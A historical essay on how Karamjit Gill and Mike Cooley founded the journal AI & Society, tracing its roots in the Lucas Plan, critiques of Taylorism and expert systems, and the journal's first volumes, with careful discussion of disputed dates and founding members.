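# The founding of the journal AI &amp; Society by Karamjit S. Gill

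## The debates about work, skill and machines behind the journal

*AI & Society* is an academic journal on artificial intelligence and its social, cultural and ethical consequences. Karamjit S. Gill, who directed a research centre in Brighton on the social and educational uses of computing, founded it with Mike Cooley (1934–2020), an Irish-born aerospace engineer and trade unionist who became the first chairman of its board. Springer publishes it, and the first issue is dated July 1987. The founding matters to the history of AI criticism because many of the journal's ideas came from outside AI. Engineers and shop stewards developed them in the 1970s, in disputes over machine tools, drawing offices and redundancies, and Gill and Cooley later applied them to software that its makers called intelligent.

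### Taylorism and the loss of skill

Taylorism is a way of organising work named after the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who called it Scientific Management. Someone from the office watches a job, times each movement, breaks the job into small steps and writes down how the worker should do each one. Managers then plan the work and workers carry it out. Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, quotes Taylor as wanting the workman "told minutely just what he is to do", and as calling any improvement the workman makes to the instructions "fatal to success".

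Firms adopted Taylor's method because it saves time, but its critics say it removes skill. A turner, who shapes metal on a lathe, once decided how to cut a part. With instruction sheets, the office made that decision instead, and after some years nobody on the shop floor was able to make it. Cooley conceded that Taylor's division of labour had at first made office work more demanding, because the planning moved there, but he thought it naive to expect design offices to escape the same process. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century pioneer of computing, had already written that the division of labour works for mental operations as well as mechanical ones.

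Cooley thought computer-aided design supplied the means. His example from architecture was HARNESS, a software package that treated a building as a communication route. The architect could arrange ready-made elements along the route but had no say in what those elements were. Architects from one local authority told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers regarded them as deskilled. This is testimony from a single meeting, and Cooley himself asked for research into whether the method or employers' use of it was at fault.

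### The Lucas Plan

Cooley came to these views at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft systems that did about half its business in defence. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) recounts that the company laid off some 5,000 workers between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards, the union representatives in each workplace, had begun meeting in 1969 as a "combine committee" that spanned the company's sites and separate unions.

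Their first big fight went badly. Cooley said in his *Acceptance speech* for the 1981 Right Livelihood Award that workers occupied a London plant in 1972 to stop its closure, but demanded only to go on making the same products. Morale sank, the occupiers stayed home on the sixth weekend, and a demolition crew took the roof off. In discussions afterwards, one worker asked why they could not use their skills to make things that helped people. The committee wrote to 180 outside experts and got three useful replies. It then sent a questionnaire to its own workforce, as Cooley thought it should have done first, asking people to think as consumers as well as producers.

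The committee presented the result, the Lucas Plan, at a press conference in a Fleet Street pub in January 1976. (McLoughlin in one place puts publication in 1975, when the stewards were still drafting.) It ran to some 200 pages and 150 products. Among them were:

- a kidney dialysis machine, which the designers made portable enough for a patient to wear
- the Hobcart, a small vehicle for children with spina bifida
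- a heat pump for houses
- a bus that could also run on railway lines.

In their summary, the *Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee Corporate Plan* (1976), the stewards gave two aims: to protect members' jobs if aerospace shrank further, and to make sure that some of the new products met social needs. The phrase "socially useful technology" comes from this movement and means technology that people choose and design to meet such needs. The stewards also questioned how they worked, and their summary included job redesign, the demand that leads to the journal. Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial that borrows the title of Cooley's book, calls Cooley the plan's architect, though Cooley himself credits the workforce.

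Lucas rejected the plan. Its managers replied that aircraft, including military ones, already had a social use, and they refused to recognise the committee as a negotiating body. Tony Benn, the Labour industry secretary, had encouraged the stewards in 1974, but later ministers sent them to the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, whose leaders said their constitution had no provision for recognising combine committees. In 1980 Lucas dismissed Cooley, alleging that he spent too much time on union business and the concerns of society, according to Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley*. Some of the products were made elsewhere. Young offenders in a Borstal built about 500 Hobcarts, and Right Livelihood states that manufacturers later produced most of the plan's technical ideas, often with less regard for their social purpose.

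The plan had serious critics as well as obstructive ones. Les Huckfield, one of the ministers, thought a large move from military to civil production would take about five years and would first require winning new markets. Grahame Thompson, reviewing a book on the committee for *Marxism Today* in 1982, argued that a working prototype does not prove a product is viable, and that the stewards had hardly examined what "socially useful" meant. Somebody might reasonably call national defence useful. McLoughlin considers this review arguably the most considered critique of the committee. It does identify a real weakness, because the Lucas workers showed that they could design things people needed but not that they could sell them, and they left open who should decide what counts as a need.

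### *Architect or Bee?*

Cooley set out the general argument in *Architect or bee?* (1980), a 104-page book from a small press in Slough, subtitled *The Human/Technology Relationship*. The Hogarth Press published a revised edition, *Architect or bee?* (1987), which was nearly twice as long and subtitled *The Human Price of Technology*. The title comes from Karl Marx, who observed that a bee builds better cells than many architects could, but that even the worst architect imagines the building before constructing it.

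The argument starts from the claim that skilled work joins hand and brain. The person who makes the thing also pictures it beforehand and adjusts the picture along the way. An employer who wants to split the two must first record the worker's skill in a form a machine can store, such as coordinates or commands. The machine can then repeat the operation, and the worker's part shrinks to choosing among the options the program allows. Because the machine handles only quantities, what people can measure begins to count for more than what they can only judge. Orlando Hill, reviewing a 2015 reprint for the socialist site Counterfire, describes this as the system's objective decision dominating the designer's value judgement. The worker also has to keep up with the machine's speed. Gill summarises the result as judgement turned into calculation and the human being into "an appendage of the machine".

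Cooley told a story to show where this leads. A designer who had only ever worked with coordinates on a screen put a decimal point one place too far to the right in the drawing of an igniter, a part like a spark plug. Deskilled workers on the shop floor made it ten times too big, and when they put it on the designer's desk, the designer saw nothing wrong. Cooley's statistics are less convincing than his stories. In the 1981 speech he said that a worker's *creativity* at such equipment falls by 30% in the first hour and 80% in the second, but in 1987 he gave almost the same figures for a designer's *efficiency*. Because creativity and efficiency are different things, the figures are weak evidence.

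Cooley still wanted to use computers, but in human-centred systems, which use and extend people's skill and judgement without replacing people or making them serve the machine. For the lathe, he and his colleagues studied what a skilled turner does and looked for a way to connect that to a computer. The turner would still judge things such as how rigid the set-up was, and the machine would supply precision and computing power. Gill describes the general idea as a symbiosis of human skill and the machine's capacity to calculate. In the 1987 edition, Cooley also drew a scale that runs from data through information and knowledge to wisdom and then action. Satinder P. Gill (2023) reproduces it in *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures*, with calculation at the data end and judgement at the other.

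People who favour "symbiosis" can still disagree, however, about how to combine people and computers. Cooley criticised the idea of sorting a job into routine and creative parts and giving the routine parts to the machine, which he called "a Taylorist notion". He argued that designers go back and forth between figures and judgement, and cannot say in advance when they will need judgement. A human-centred system therefore has to leave the person in charge of the whole sequence, which makes it much harder to build than a tool that only takes over the routine parts.

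Cooley also applied the argument to the left. He criticised Lenin's 1918 proposal to adopt Taylor's system in Soviet industry, arguing that people under such constraints at work would never develop the confidence to run a society. Hill points out that Cooley's own colleagues are a counterexample, since they worked in that kind of industry and still wrote the Lucas Plan.

Similar movements existed elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, under the name "humanisation of work and technology", researchers and unions tried to redesign jobs and machines together. In Scandinavia, unions and computer scientists worked on ways for employees to help design the systems they would use. Karamjit Gill adds an Italian tradition "of empathy", a much vaguer label. The German and Scandinavian movements began before the Lucas Plan, though it may have spurred them on, and Gill calls it a catalyst for both. The Norwegian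 metalworkers' union began its project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard in the early 1970s, and the West German government launched its humanisation programme in 1974.

### Tacit knowledge and expert systems

Cooley wanted to protect what the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), called tacit knowledge. This is knowledge that people show in skilled practice but cannot fully put into words or rules. When the Lucas designers needed an axle for their road-rail bus, they skipped the stress calculations and asked a worker how thick it should be. The worker, who had spent a lifetime making axles, said 35 millimetres. They made it that thick, and Cooley reported that it worked perfectly.

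This became a question about AI because of expert systems, which were typical of 1980s AI. These programs apply rules drawn from human specialists to give advice or make decisions. DENDRAL, an early one from Stanford, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. To build such a program, an engineer interviews a specialist, writes the answers down as if-then rules, tries the rules on cases and goes back to the specialist with the failures. Textbook facts are easy to capture this way, but the rules of thumb that make someone good at the job are harder, because specialists can report only what they can put into words. Satinder Gill recalls a "zealous mission" in the 1980s and 1990s to get this knowledge out of experts' heads, during which AI developers came to treat it as a "bottleneck" and lost sight of its value. Peter Brödner (2019), a German researcher who had joined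 the journal's founding boards, writes that if all knowledge were explicit, algorithms could represent all of it. He thinks instead that skill is embodied and grows out of acting in the world.

Expert systems can still do well where specialists work largely from facts and rules they can state, as in the area of chemistry DENDRAL covered. Neural networks, which have since displaced hand-written rules in most of AI, learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. This avoids much of the bottleneck but doesn't address Cooley's other complaint, that the skill ends up in the machine and the worker is left without it.

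### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to giving computers certain tasks even if they could perform them well. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists imagined automating therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has the subtitle *From Judgment to Calculation*, and the journal adopted this contrast. Calculation means reaching a result by following rules, while judgment, in Weizenbaum's sense, means choosing in the light of values that a person acquires by living a human life among other people. Because a computer has had no such life, he thought it would be wrong to make one a judge in court, even if its verdicts always matched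 those of a good human judge. He concluded that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, or use them to replace relationships that depend on respect and understanding.

Whether one accepts Weizenbaum's argument depends on what makes a decision good. Someone who cares only about outcomes will ask why a defendant should accept a human judge when a machine would judge better. Weizenbaum would have to answer that the defendant is owed, among other things, a hearing from another person, which a machine cannot give however accurate it is. Donald Michie, who led machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh, rejected the argument. Powell (2023) reports in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that Michie held reason and technology to be on balance forces for good and called Weizenbaum's book "demagogy".

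### Concern inside AI research

In June 1972, four years before Weizenbaum's book, Michie brought nine other men, most of them AI researchers, to the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. The meeting, which Powell reconstructs from archives, does not fit easily with accounts in which a few humanists warn a complacent profession. Gill credits human-centred thinkers with seeing the trouble with "instrumental rationality" early on, and histories of computing have often cast Weizenbaum as a lone heretic. The meeting's reading list included Weizenbaum's paper "On the impact of the computer on society" and a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had co-founded Michie's department. Gregory had considered the prospect of a machine judge and concluded that the problem was a moral one, which no measurement of outcomes could resolve. Weizenbaum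 later took a similar position.

The group listed dangers that are still relevant. They feared that people would lose freedom as decisions passed to machines, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They also feared that rulers would gain new means of "social detection, persuasion and coercion", and that countries would compete ruthlessly over machine intelligence. But John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, said it was "too early to speculate", and expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies. In their signed conclusion, the group put off action and asked for more time for the technology to develop.

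Powell thinks the plea that it was too early was disingenuous and partly connected with money. A government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to steer British funding away from Michie's kind of research, and the agenda, which covered only threats when the meeting was first proposed, had grown to include benefits by the time it took place. The link to Lighthill is a plausible inference from timing and correspondence. The panel consisted of computing researchers from universities and industry, apart from a director of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a layman. It included no trade unionists. The villa's director wrote that the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie seems to have come to a similar view. He invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams to a follow-up meeting in Greece, but he could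 not find the money or the participants in 1974, 1975 or 1976.

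## How Gill founded the journal, 1981 to 1987

In the 1980s Gill held the kind of broad meeting on AI and society in Brighton that Michie had not managed to organise, and the journal grew out of it. Most of this account comes from two editorials that Gill wrote about thirty years later. *Transformative engagement*, published in AI & Society in 2015, emphasises the work in Brighton. The 2016 editorial honours Cooley, who was giving up the chairmanship in poor health, so Gill had good reason to be generous about Cooley's part. Library records can show when the journal appeared and who published it, but not who suggested what to whom.

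### The Brighton project and the SEAKE Centre

Gill worked at Brighton Polytechnic, which became the University of Brighton in 1992. In 1981 he launched the Computer-Aided Animated Arts Theatre (CAAAT) project there to design interactive tools for children with learning difficulties. It combined art, speech, language and performance with robotics and other technology. Gill says the project put into practice what it means to "design machines with purpose", by which he means starting from what people need a machine for rather than what it can calculate. The wording probably came later, since it echoes *Machines with a Purpose*, a 1990 book by the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock. The 2015 editorial describes the project's aims, but neither editorial gives its results, so it is unclear whether the tools helped the children.

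The same year, Gill came across Cooley's *Architect or Bee?* at a summer school at the University of Sussex. He began working with Cooley four years later. In the meantime, he used CAAAT as the basis for a research centre called Social and Educational Applications of Knowledge Engineering (SEAKE). Knowledge engineering means getting rules from specialists to build expert systems. Its limits later became one of the journal's main subjects, but at this stage Gill seems to have been more interested in finding good uses for it than in opposing it.

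Education, the other half of the centre's name, was probably the larger part of its early work. David Smith brought to SEAKE the question of how computers affect the way people learn. He led a research network on computers in education for the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funding body. Gill thus came to human-centred systems through education, unlike Cooley, who had come to them through his work in a drawing office.

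### The conference and the book

SEAKE ran annual workshops and conferences under the title "Artificial Intelligence for Society". Gill dates the first conference to 1983. According to the 2015 editorial, Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language and logic, chaired it with the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but in 2016 Gill named only Dummett as chair and listed Boden among the participants. Other participants included Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, and two Italian sociologists, Massimo Negrotti and Achille Ardigò. During the conference, someone Gill does not name proposed a humanistic forum for AI as an alternative to computational cognition, the view that thinking is a form of computation.

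Richard Ennals, another participant, remembered the conference as taking place in 1985, according to *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, which the journal published in 2025. Ennals was then at Imperial College London and helped run research for the Alvey Directorate, which ran the British government's advanced computing programme. At the conference he proposed a "Strategic Health Initiative", which would apply AI and other advanced computing to health care. He expected it to help the economy as well as patients, and to attract good researchers, because they prefer projects they believe in and "their brains cannot simply be hired for whatever purpose".

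The two dates may belong to different meetings. If SEAKE held conferences every year, Gill could be right about the first one and Ennals about a later one. But Gill says that *Artificial Intelligence for Society*, the 280-page book he edited and Wiley published in 1986, is based on the proceedings of the 1983 conference, and the book includes Ennals's health proposal. The proposal's name plays on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars", about which Ennals also published a book in 1986. President Reagan announced the programme in March 1983, and the United States set up an organisation to run it in 1984. A paper with this title fits 1985 much better than 1983, and a one-year gap between a conference and its proceedings is also more usual than a three-year gap. Most likely, Gill's book drew at least partly on the later meeting and he has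 merged the two in his memory.

Ennals's proposal, like the Lucas Plan, aimed at socially useful technology. But the Lucas workforce had suggested the products, while Ennals wanted a national initiative led by researchers and public services. He and Cooley could agree that AI should meet social needs and still disagree about who should decide what those needs were. Critics had already put that question to the Lucas stewards.

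### A year with Cooley in London

Gill spent a sabbatical year, 1985–86, at the Greater London Enterprise Board (GLEB), which the city's Labour-run council had set up to invest in London firms and jobs. Cooley directed GLEB's technology work and had started Technology Networks, in which universities, trade unions and community organisations worked together on new products, much as the Lucas stewards had wanted to do within one company.

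Gill writes that Ken Livingstone, "the first Labour Mayor of London", brought Cooley in after Labour won the city in 1981. The title is wrong: Livingstone became leader of the Greater London Council that year, and London had no elected mayor until 2000. The mistake doesn't affect the story of the journal, but it shows that Gill was writing from memory and that details only he reports may be unreliable.

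Gill benefited from the year mainly by meeting researchers Cooley knew. They were Rosenbrock and the psychologist Martin Corbett in Britain, Peter Brödner and Felix Rauner from Germany, and Lauge Rasmussen from Denmark. All five studied how to design technology around skilled work. He also met John Palmer, a journalist at the *Guardian*. Gill already knew philosophers, AI researchers and people in education from the Brighton conference, but few people who worked on factories.

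### The American visit and the MIT seminar

Cooley also sponsored a research visit to the United States and introduced Gill to Weizenbaum, who in turn introduced him to a remarkably mixed group:

- Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT
- Seymour Papert, also at MIT, who designed computer tools with which children could learn mathematics
- Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who had argued for years that skill does not consist of following rules
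- David Noble, a historian who had studied how managers used automated machine tools to take control from machinists
- Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had written a well-known language program and later came to doubt that approach to language
- Bob Lawler, who studied how children learn with computers.

Boden put Gill in touch with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Gill also met James Finkelstein in New York and the computer scientist Derek Partridge in New Mexico.

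Lawler organised a seminar for Gill at the MIT Media Lab, where the plan for a journal developed under the working title "Knowledge and Society". The two stories are compatible, because the proposal in Brighton had been for a forum of some kind. People had wanted a place to discuss a different sort of AI for a year or more, and at MIT they decided it should be an international journal.

Gill says that both Weizenbaum and Minsky supported basing the journal in Europe. Minsky's support is more surprising than Weizenbaum's, because Minsky thought of minds as machines whose workings programs could reproduce, and the journal set out to question this kind of AI. In the 2015 editorial Gill wrote of "high priests of hard AI" who made exaggerated claims in the 1980s, and many readers would have considered Minsky the foremost of them.

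The only evidence for Minsky's support is the 2016 editorial, which appeared after both Minsky and Weizenbaum had died. Neither Minsky nor the seminar appears in the earlier editorial. Gill doesn't say why Minsky liked the idea, and Minsky may have been glad that critics had somewhere to publish without agreeing with them. The story is still plausible, since Minsky and Papert were close colleagues and Papert's work with children was similar to Gill's. If it is true, at least one leader of mainstream AI did not see the journal as an attack on the field.

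### How it became a Springer journal

Back at GLEB, Gill proposed the journal to Cooley, who agreed to support it if it focused on human-centred science and technology. They put the proposal to several publishers. Only Springer, a large academic publisher with German roots, responded well, because it liked the idea of a European journal of AI.

Gill was helped by his connection with Jamie Cameron, who had been at Wiley when it published Gill's conference book and had since moved to Springer as managing director to set up its London office. Gill recalls that Cameron liked the idea of marking the move with a new journal on technology and society. A library catalogue lists London as the place of publication of *AI & society*, which is consistent with this account but is not evidence of Cameron's role.

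Cameron also suggested changing the title from "Knowledge and Society" to *AI & Society*, and he accepted the subtitle Cooley wanted, *Journal of Human-Centred Systems*. A journal about knowledge could have covered schools, crafts and the philosophy of science, with computers as one topic among many. The new title put the technology first, at a time when governments and firms were spending heavily on it, and the subtitle described the kind of technology the founders wanted.

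In 2015 Gill gave the title a political meaning as well. He wrote that the title dates from a time when AI's promoters were exaggerating and "many politicians were claiming that there was no such thing as society", and that the journal had questioned both claims from the start. The line about society comes from Margaret Thatcher's interview with the magazine *Woman's Own* on September 23, 1987, which the magazine printed on October 31. The first issue of *AI & Society* is dated July 1987, so the title cannot have been an answer to her remark.

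By Gill's own account, a publisher suggested the title, and it has a more obvious source in the name of his conference and book, *Artificial Intelligence for Society*. The title probably took on its political meaning for him afterwards. He does not name Thatcher, and he may have had in mind the general individualism of her government, which was already several years old when the title was chosen. He had reason to be thinking about the government, since it abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, during his year at GLEB.

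Gill can fairly be called the founder because he ran the conferences, made the proposal and took it to publishers, but he could hardly have done it alone. Cooley paid for the American visit out of GLEB's resources, or at least arranged it (Gill's word is "sponsored"). He also supplied many of the contacts, set the journal's direction and became chairman of its board. Weizenbaum helped Gill make contacts in the United States, and Cameron got the journal published. Gill readily shares the credit and listed Cooley before himself among the founders.

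### July 1986 or July 1987?

Gill wrote in a 2015 editorial that scholars from three continents came together to found the journal in July 1986, but in a 2016 editorial he wrote that Springer launched it that month. The 2016 account is wrong if "launched" means published, because the library catalogue lists the first printed issue, volume 1, number 1, as July to September 1987. Kingston University's publication list also gives July 1987 for an article in that issue, *Socially useful artificial intelligence* (Ennals, 1987).

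Later issue numbers also suggest that the journal started in July 1987, not July 1986. The computer science bibliography dblp lists volume 2, number 4 as the October to December 1988 issue. The journal came out four times a year, so volume 2 must have begun in January 1988. Volume 1 would then have covered two quarters if the journal started in July 1987, but six if it started in July 1986.

Gill may have given the earlier date because he was thinking of the agreement with Springer, or he may have remembered the right month but the wrong year. The first explanation is quite possible, because his stay at GLEB ended in 1986, Cameron had been at Wiley while the 1986 book was in production, and a new journal needs about a year to recruit a board and collect articles. But the timetable would have been tight, because the American visit, the approaches to publishers and Springer's acceptance would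 all have had to happen between the autumn of 1985 and July 1986. A contract or a letter from Springer would settle the matter.

People connected with the journal have since given both 1986 and 1987 as its founding year. A description of its aims, reproduced in Paperity's *AI & SOCIETY*, has "Established in 1986", whereas its managing editor's profile, the University of Cambridge's *Satinder Gill*, gives 1987. The journal labelled the first issue of 2013 its 25th anniversary volume (Springer Professional's *Issue 1/2013*, 2013), but Karamjit Gill wrote of a 30th anniversary only three years later. In the 2015 editorial, he put the founding in July 1986 but also wrote that the journal began "28 years ago", which would be 1987. The first issue is best dated to July 1987, and the decision to publish was probably made in 1986.

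The North American launch also took place in 1987, at a meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group that campaigned against dangerous uses of computing, especially in weapons. Winograd chaired the meeting with help from Doug Schuler, who later joined the journal's advisory board. Gill described the meeting as a workshop in Seattle in one editorial and as the group's annual conference in the other.

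### The founding board

Gill counts 35 people as founders across his two editorials, including himself. The table groups them by country and by whether he counts them as founders in both editorials or only one. Where he gives neither a country nor a university, the table uses the country where the person is known to have worked, or Britain if that is unclear. It also lists the field each person is best known for, except for four people whose field is unclear.

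| Country | In both editorials | In one editorial only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mike Cooley, Howard Rosenbrock (engineering); Margaret Boden (cognitive science); Alan Bundy, Richard Ennals, Ajit Narayanan (AI); Karamjit Gill, David Smith (computers in education); John Palmer (journalism); Bob Muller; Janet Vaux | Michael Dummett (philosophy); Martin Corbett, Satinder Gill (psychology); Swasti Mitter (economics); Mahesh Uppal |
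| United States | Joseph Weizenbaum, Terry Winograd (computer science); Hubert Dreyfus, Daniel Dennett (philosophy) | Marvin Minsky (AI); Seymour Papert, Bob Lawler (computers and learning); Derek Partridge (computer science); David Noble (history); James Finkelstein |
| Germany | Felix Rauner (vocational education) | Peter Brödner (production engineering) |
| Italy | Massimo Negrotti, Achille Ardigò (sociology) | |
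| Sweden | | Bo Göranzon (working life) |
| Norway | | Tore Nordenstam, Kjell Johannessen (philosophy) |
| Denmark | | Lauge Rasmussen (work and technology) |
| Japan | | Katsuhiko Nakamura (computer science) |

Gill wrote these lists from memory, and they contain mistakes. In 2015 he named Ennals twice and placed Narayanan in New Zealand, where Narayanan worked much later; in the 1980s he was at Exeter. In the 2015 editorial Gill also listed Göranzon among the founders of July 1986. But in 2016 he wrote that Göranzon first came to see him in Brighton because the journal and the conference book had caught his attention, so Göranzon can hardly have helped to found the journal. Minsky's membership is also doubtful. Gill wrote in 2016 that the people he met in America "were all to join" the founding boards, which would include Minsky, but he may just have worded the sentence loosely.

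The evidence for one member, presumably Bob Muller, is somewhat earlier. The journal published Muller (2002), *Celebrating the first anniversary of death of the founding member*, whose full title refers to the advisory board. The inside cover of the first issue would be the best check on the other members, since journals normally print their boards there.

Even without the doubtful names, the board was more varied than Michie's group at Lake Como, which had no philosophers or sociologists. Its members disagreed about whether human understanding is computation. Dreyfus and Weizenbaum rejected the idea, while Dennett and Boden had defended computational accounts of the mind and Bundy built programs that reasoned. Gill and Cooley had recruited people from both sides, although they themselves wanted an alternative to computational cognition. Most of the board were still academics, and Cooley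 is the only member known chiefly for trade union work.

According to the tribute to Ennals, the founders also launched an AI for Society Club around the time of the journal's founding. Its members were to work in groups on applying AI to social problems, which they first had to understand. A gap in understanding between AI specialists and ordinary citizens limited what the club could achieve.

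## What the first volumes argued, 1987 to 1989

Gill's later accounts of the journal's early purpose contradict each other. In *Transformative engagement* he called it a "journal of machine intelligence in 1980s" that turned to human-centred systems in the 1990s. A year later, in the editorial honouring Cooley, he reversed the order, with human-centred systems in the first decade and machine intelligence afterwards. An undated library record, UCLouvain's *A I & Society*, gives a subtitle that covers both, "the journal of human-centered systems and machine intelligence". The early articles are better evidence than these descriptions. From the first issue, the journal published both people who built AI programs and people who thought such programs left out much of what skilled workers know.

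### The first issue

Ennals wrote the first article, "Socially useful artificial intelligence", which applied the Lucas workers' phrase to AI. *A tribute to Richard Ennals* restates his general case that researchers who take no part in deciding how people use their technology are still responsible for the result. According to the tribute, one definition of AI in the 1980s was the bits of computer science that "do not quite work yet". Ennals concluded from this that if faults often appear only when people use a program, its developers have to understand the hospital or office where it will run. He also thought knowledge engineers had been wrong to assume that one exact language could hold everything an expert knows. However, the tribute draws on decades of his writing, so it cannot show which of these points he had already made in 1987.

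Margaret Boden addressed public fears about misuse, unemployment and dehumanisation in *Artificial Intelligence: Cannibal or Missionary?*, an article that the journal later reprinted (Boden, 2007). She replied that AI can lead people to respect "the enormous power and complexity of the human mind". Researchers who try to program something everyone does easily, such as following a story, soon find out how much knowledge it takes.

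Boden's title refers to a puzzle that AI researchers often used. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. She cites a 1980 paper in which John McCarthy discussed it. People assume that there is no bridge and that the boat doesn't leak, but a program needs some method for ruling such things out. Boden thought it dangerous that programs could appear to have common sense, because the public would overestimate their ability to reason. She concluded that people should not hand their responsibilities over to programs.

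Weizenbaum would have agreed with Boden's conclusion but not with her reason for it. Her warning rests on the limits of programs, so it becomes less convincing as programs improve. Weizenbaum objected to computer judges regardless of those limits.

Bo Göranzon, of the Swedish Center for Working Life in Stockholm, asked what people need to know to use computers well. In *The Practice of the Use of Computers*, a book version of the article, Göranzon (1988) distinguished propositional knowledge, which people can state, from practical skill and from what he called knowledge of familiarity. People gain familiarity by working through many cases and learning from others who have done so. His examples included a boat-builder, a photographer measuring light and someone looking for an error in a computer program. He complained that people who talked of an "information society" overrated theory at the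 expense of skill and ignored familiarity altogether. He also argued that designers need a different theory to build a computer than researchers need to understand how people work with one.

Alan Bundy, by contrast, trusted logic. His article was a version of his acceptance lecture for the 1986 SPL-Insight Award, and he describes it as "something of a personal credo" in a reprint, *AI Bridges and Dreams* (Bundy, 2007). He compared building expert systems with building bridges. An engineer who understands the forces in a bridge can work out whether a new design will stand before it is built, and Bundy wanted AI to have a similar foundation. He therefore asked governments and firms to fund basic research as well as applications. He cited results of such research at Edinburgh, including PRESS, a program that solved algebraic equations, and a program that helped ecologists build models.

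Bundy and Göranzon could both be right about different kinds of work. Mathematicians can write down the rules of algebra, so a program like PRESS loses little by working from them. A photographer judging the light, however, may not be able to say what she bases her judgment on. Fields such as medicine and law are difficult cases because they need both kinds of knowledge, and many of the journal's later articles are about them.

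The issue also contained *AI and accountability*, a sharp three-page comment by another AI researcher, Narayanan (1987). It described two tendencies in the field, which Digital Humanities Now's *Good AI Computing Well* summarises. Narayanan called one "Implement and be damned". Its followers wrote programs to do an expert's job efficiently, and often only the programming language made them AI. He called the other "We're working on it", after researchers who promised systems that would run a nuclear power station or stop incoming missiles. He thought both put profit before people and trusted too much in the accuracy of computers. As long as ordinary people had no part in AI, he wrote, it would "remain unaccountable for whatever products it produces".

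Cooley wrote the remaining article of the six. Bundy, Ennals and Narayanan all worked in AI, and Boden was one of its best-known philosophical defenders, so only Cooley and Göranzon came from outside the field. Narayanan may well have made the issue's harshest criticism of AI researchers.

### Programming a machine tool by hand

Cooley's article repeated his case against deskilling but also described attempts to design machines differently. One of these, analogic part programming, was the subject of David Gossard's 1975 doctoral thesis at MIT and shows what "human-centred" meant to an engineer.

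The usual method at the time was numerical control. A programmer in an office studied the drawing of a part, described its shape in coordinates, and chose the cutting speeds and the order of the cuts. The programmer wrote all this in a symbolic language, which a computer turned into instructions for the machine. The machinist loaded the instructions and stood by. If the programmer had made the tool cut so deep that a thin bar bent, the machinist might hear the trouble before anyone else, but often had no easy way to change the program.

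In analogic part programming, the machinist writes the program by doing something close to ordinary machining. A screen shows the metal and the cutting tool, and hand controls move the tool on the screen much as the handwheels of a lathe move a real one. The machinist makes a cut, checks the new shape and tries again if it is wrong. The computer records the path of the tool and converts it into a program, which the machine can repeat as often as the firm likes. The machinist decides how to make the part, and the computer does the calculation, storage and repetition.

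Engineers had tried a simpler version in the 1940s, called record-playback, in which a machinist cut the first part on a real machine while a tape recorded the movements. Numerical control displaced it, partly because the United States Air Force wanted parts with complex curves, which a mathematical description could define more exactly than a person turning handles. Hand programming is therefore better suited to ordinary turned and milled parts than to an aircraft wing.

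Once a firm owns the recording, the hardware cannot stop it from making the same part without the machinist, which is what Cooley feared would happen when machines stored workers' skill. The design protects skill only if machinists keep programming new parts and correcting old programs, and that depends on how managers and unions organise the work.

In a 1988 article on human-centred computer-integrated manufacturing, Felix Rauner, Lauge Rasmussen and Martin Corbett extended the approach from one machine to a whole factory. Computer-integrated manufacturing connects the computers a firm uses for design, planning and machining. This makes the question of control more pressing, because a central office can use the links to send orders, or a workshop can use them to plan its own day. The three worked together on a European Community project to develop human-centred systems of this kind.

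### Philosophy and the Swedish network

In 1988 Hubert Dreyfus traced the idea that intelligence consists of following rules back to Socrates, who asked experts for the principle behind their judgements and was dissatisfied when they gave him examples. Plato then required the principles to be strict rules that took nothing for granted. On Dreyfus's account, Descartes, Hobbes and Leibniz refined this idea, and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned it into a research programme. Dreyfus thought that people instead start with rules and stop using them as they gain experience. A beginner learning to drive changes gear at a certain speed, for example, but an experienced driver responds to the situation. A knowledge engineer who asks an expert for rules may therefore get the ones the expert learned as a beginner.

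A defender of expert systems could reply that the expert still follows the rules, only faster and without noticing. Dreyfus's description of what skill feels like cannot rule this out, because people can't reliably report what goes on in their own brains. But even if the reply is right, the knowledge engineer faces the same bottleneck, since experts can't easily state rules they don't notice themselves following.

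The Norwegian philosopher Kjell Johannessen approached the same problem through Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in an article on rule-following and tacit knowledge. A rule does not settle how to apply it to a new case. Someone could write a second rule to explain the first, but the second would need interpreting as well, and so on without end. At some point people have to know how to go on without another rule, and they learn this by taking part in a practice with others. If this is right, adding rules to an expert system cannot solve the problem, because the new rules also need interpreting. The argument has less force against neural networks, which learn from examples, roughly as Johannessen thought people do.

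Johannessen belonged to a network on language, culture and AI that Göranzon led. The Center for Working Life issued two volumes of papers from a symposium on "Culture, Language and Artificial Intelligence" in 1987, with contributions by Gill and Ennals, and the network held an international conference under the same title in Stockholm in 1988. The journal's last issue of 1988 began with articles on the network's themes. Göranzon and two colleagues wrote about dialogue, Benjamin Tilghman wrote about what Wittgenstein called "seeing-as", and Johannessen also contributed. Göranzon and Ingela Josefson edited a book from the network, *Knowledge, Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in 1988. It included Göranzon's article from the journal's first issue. Papers from the Stockholm conference were published in 1990.

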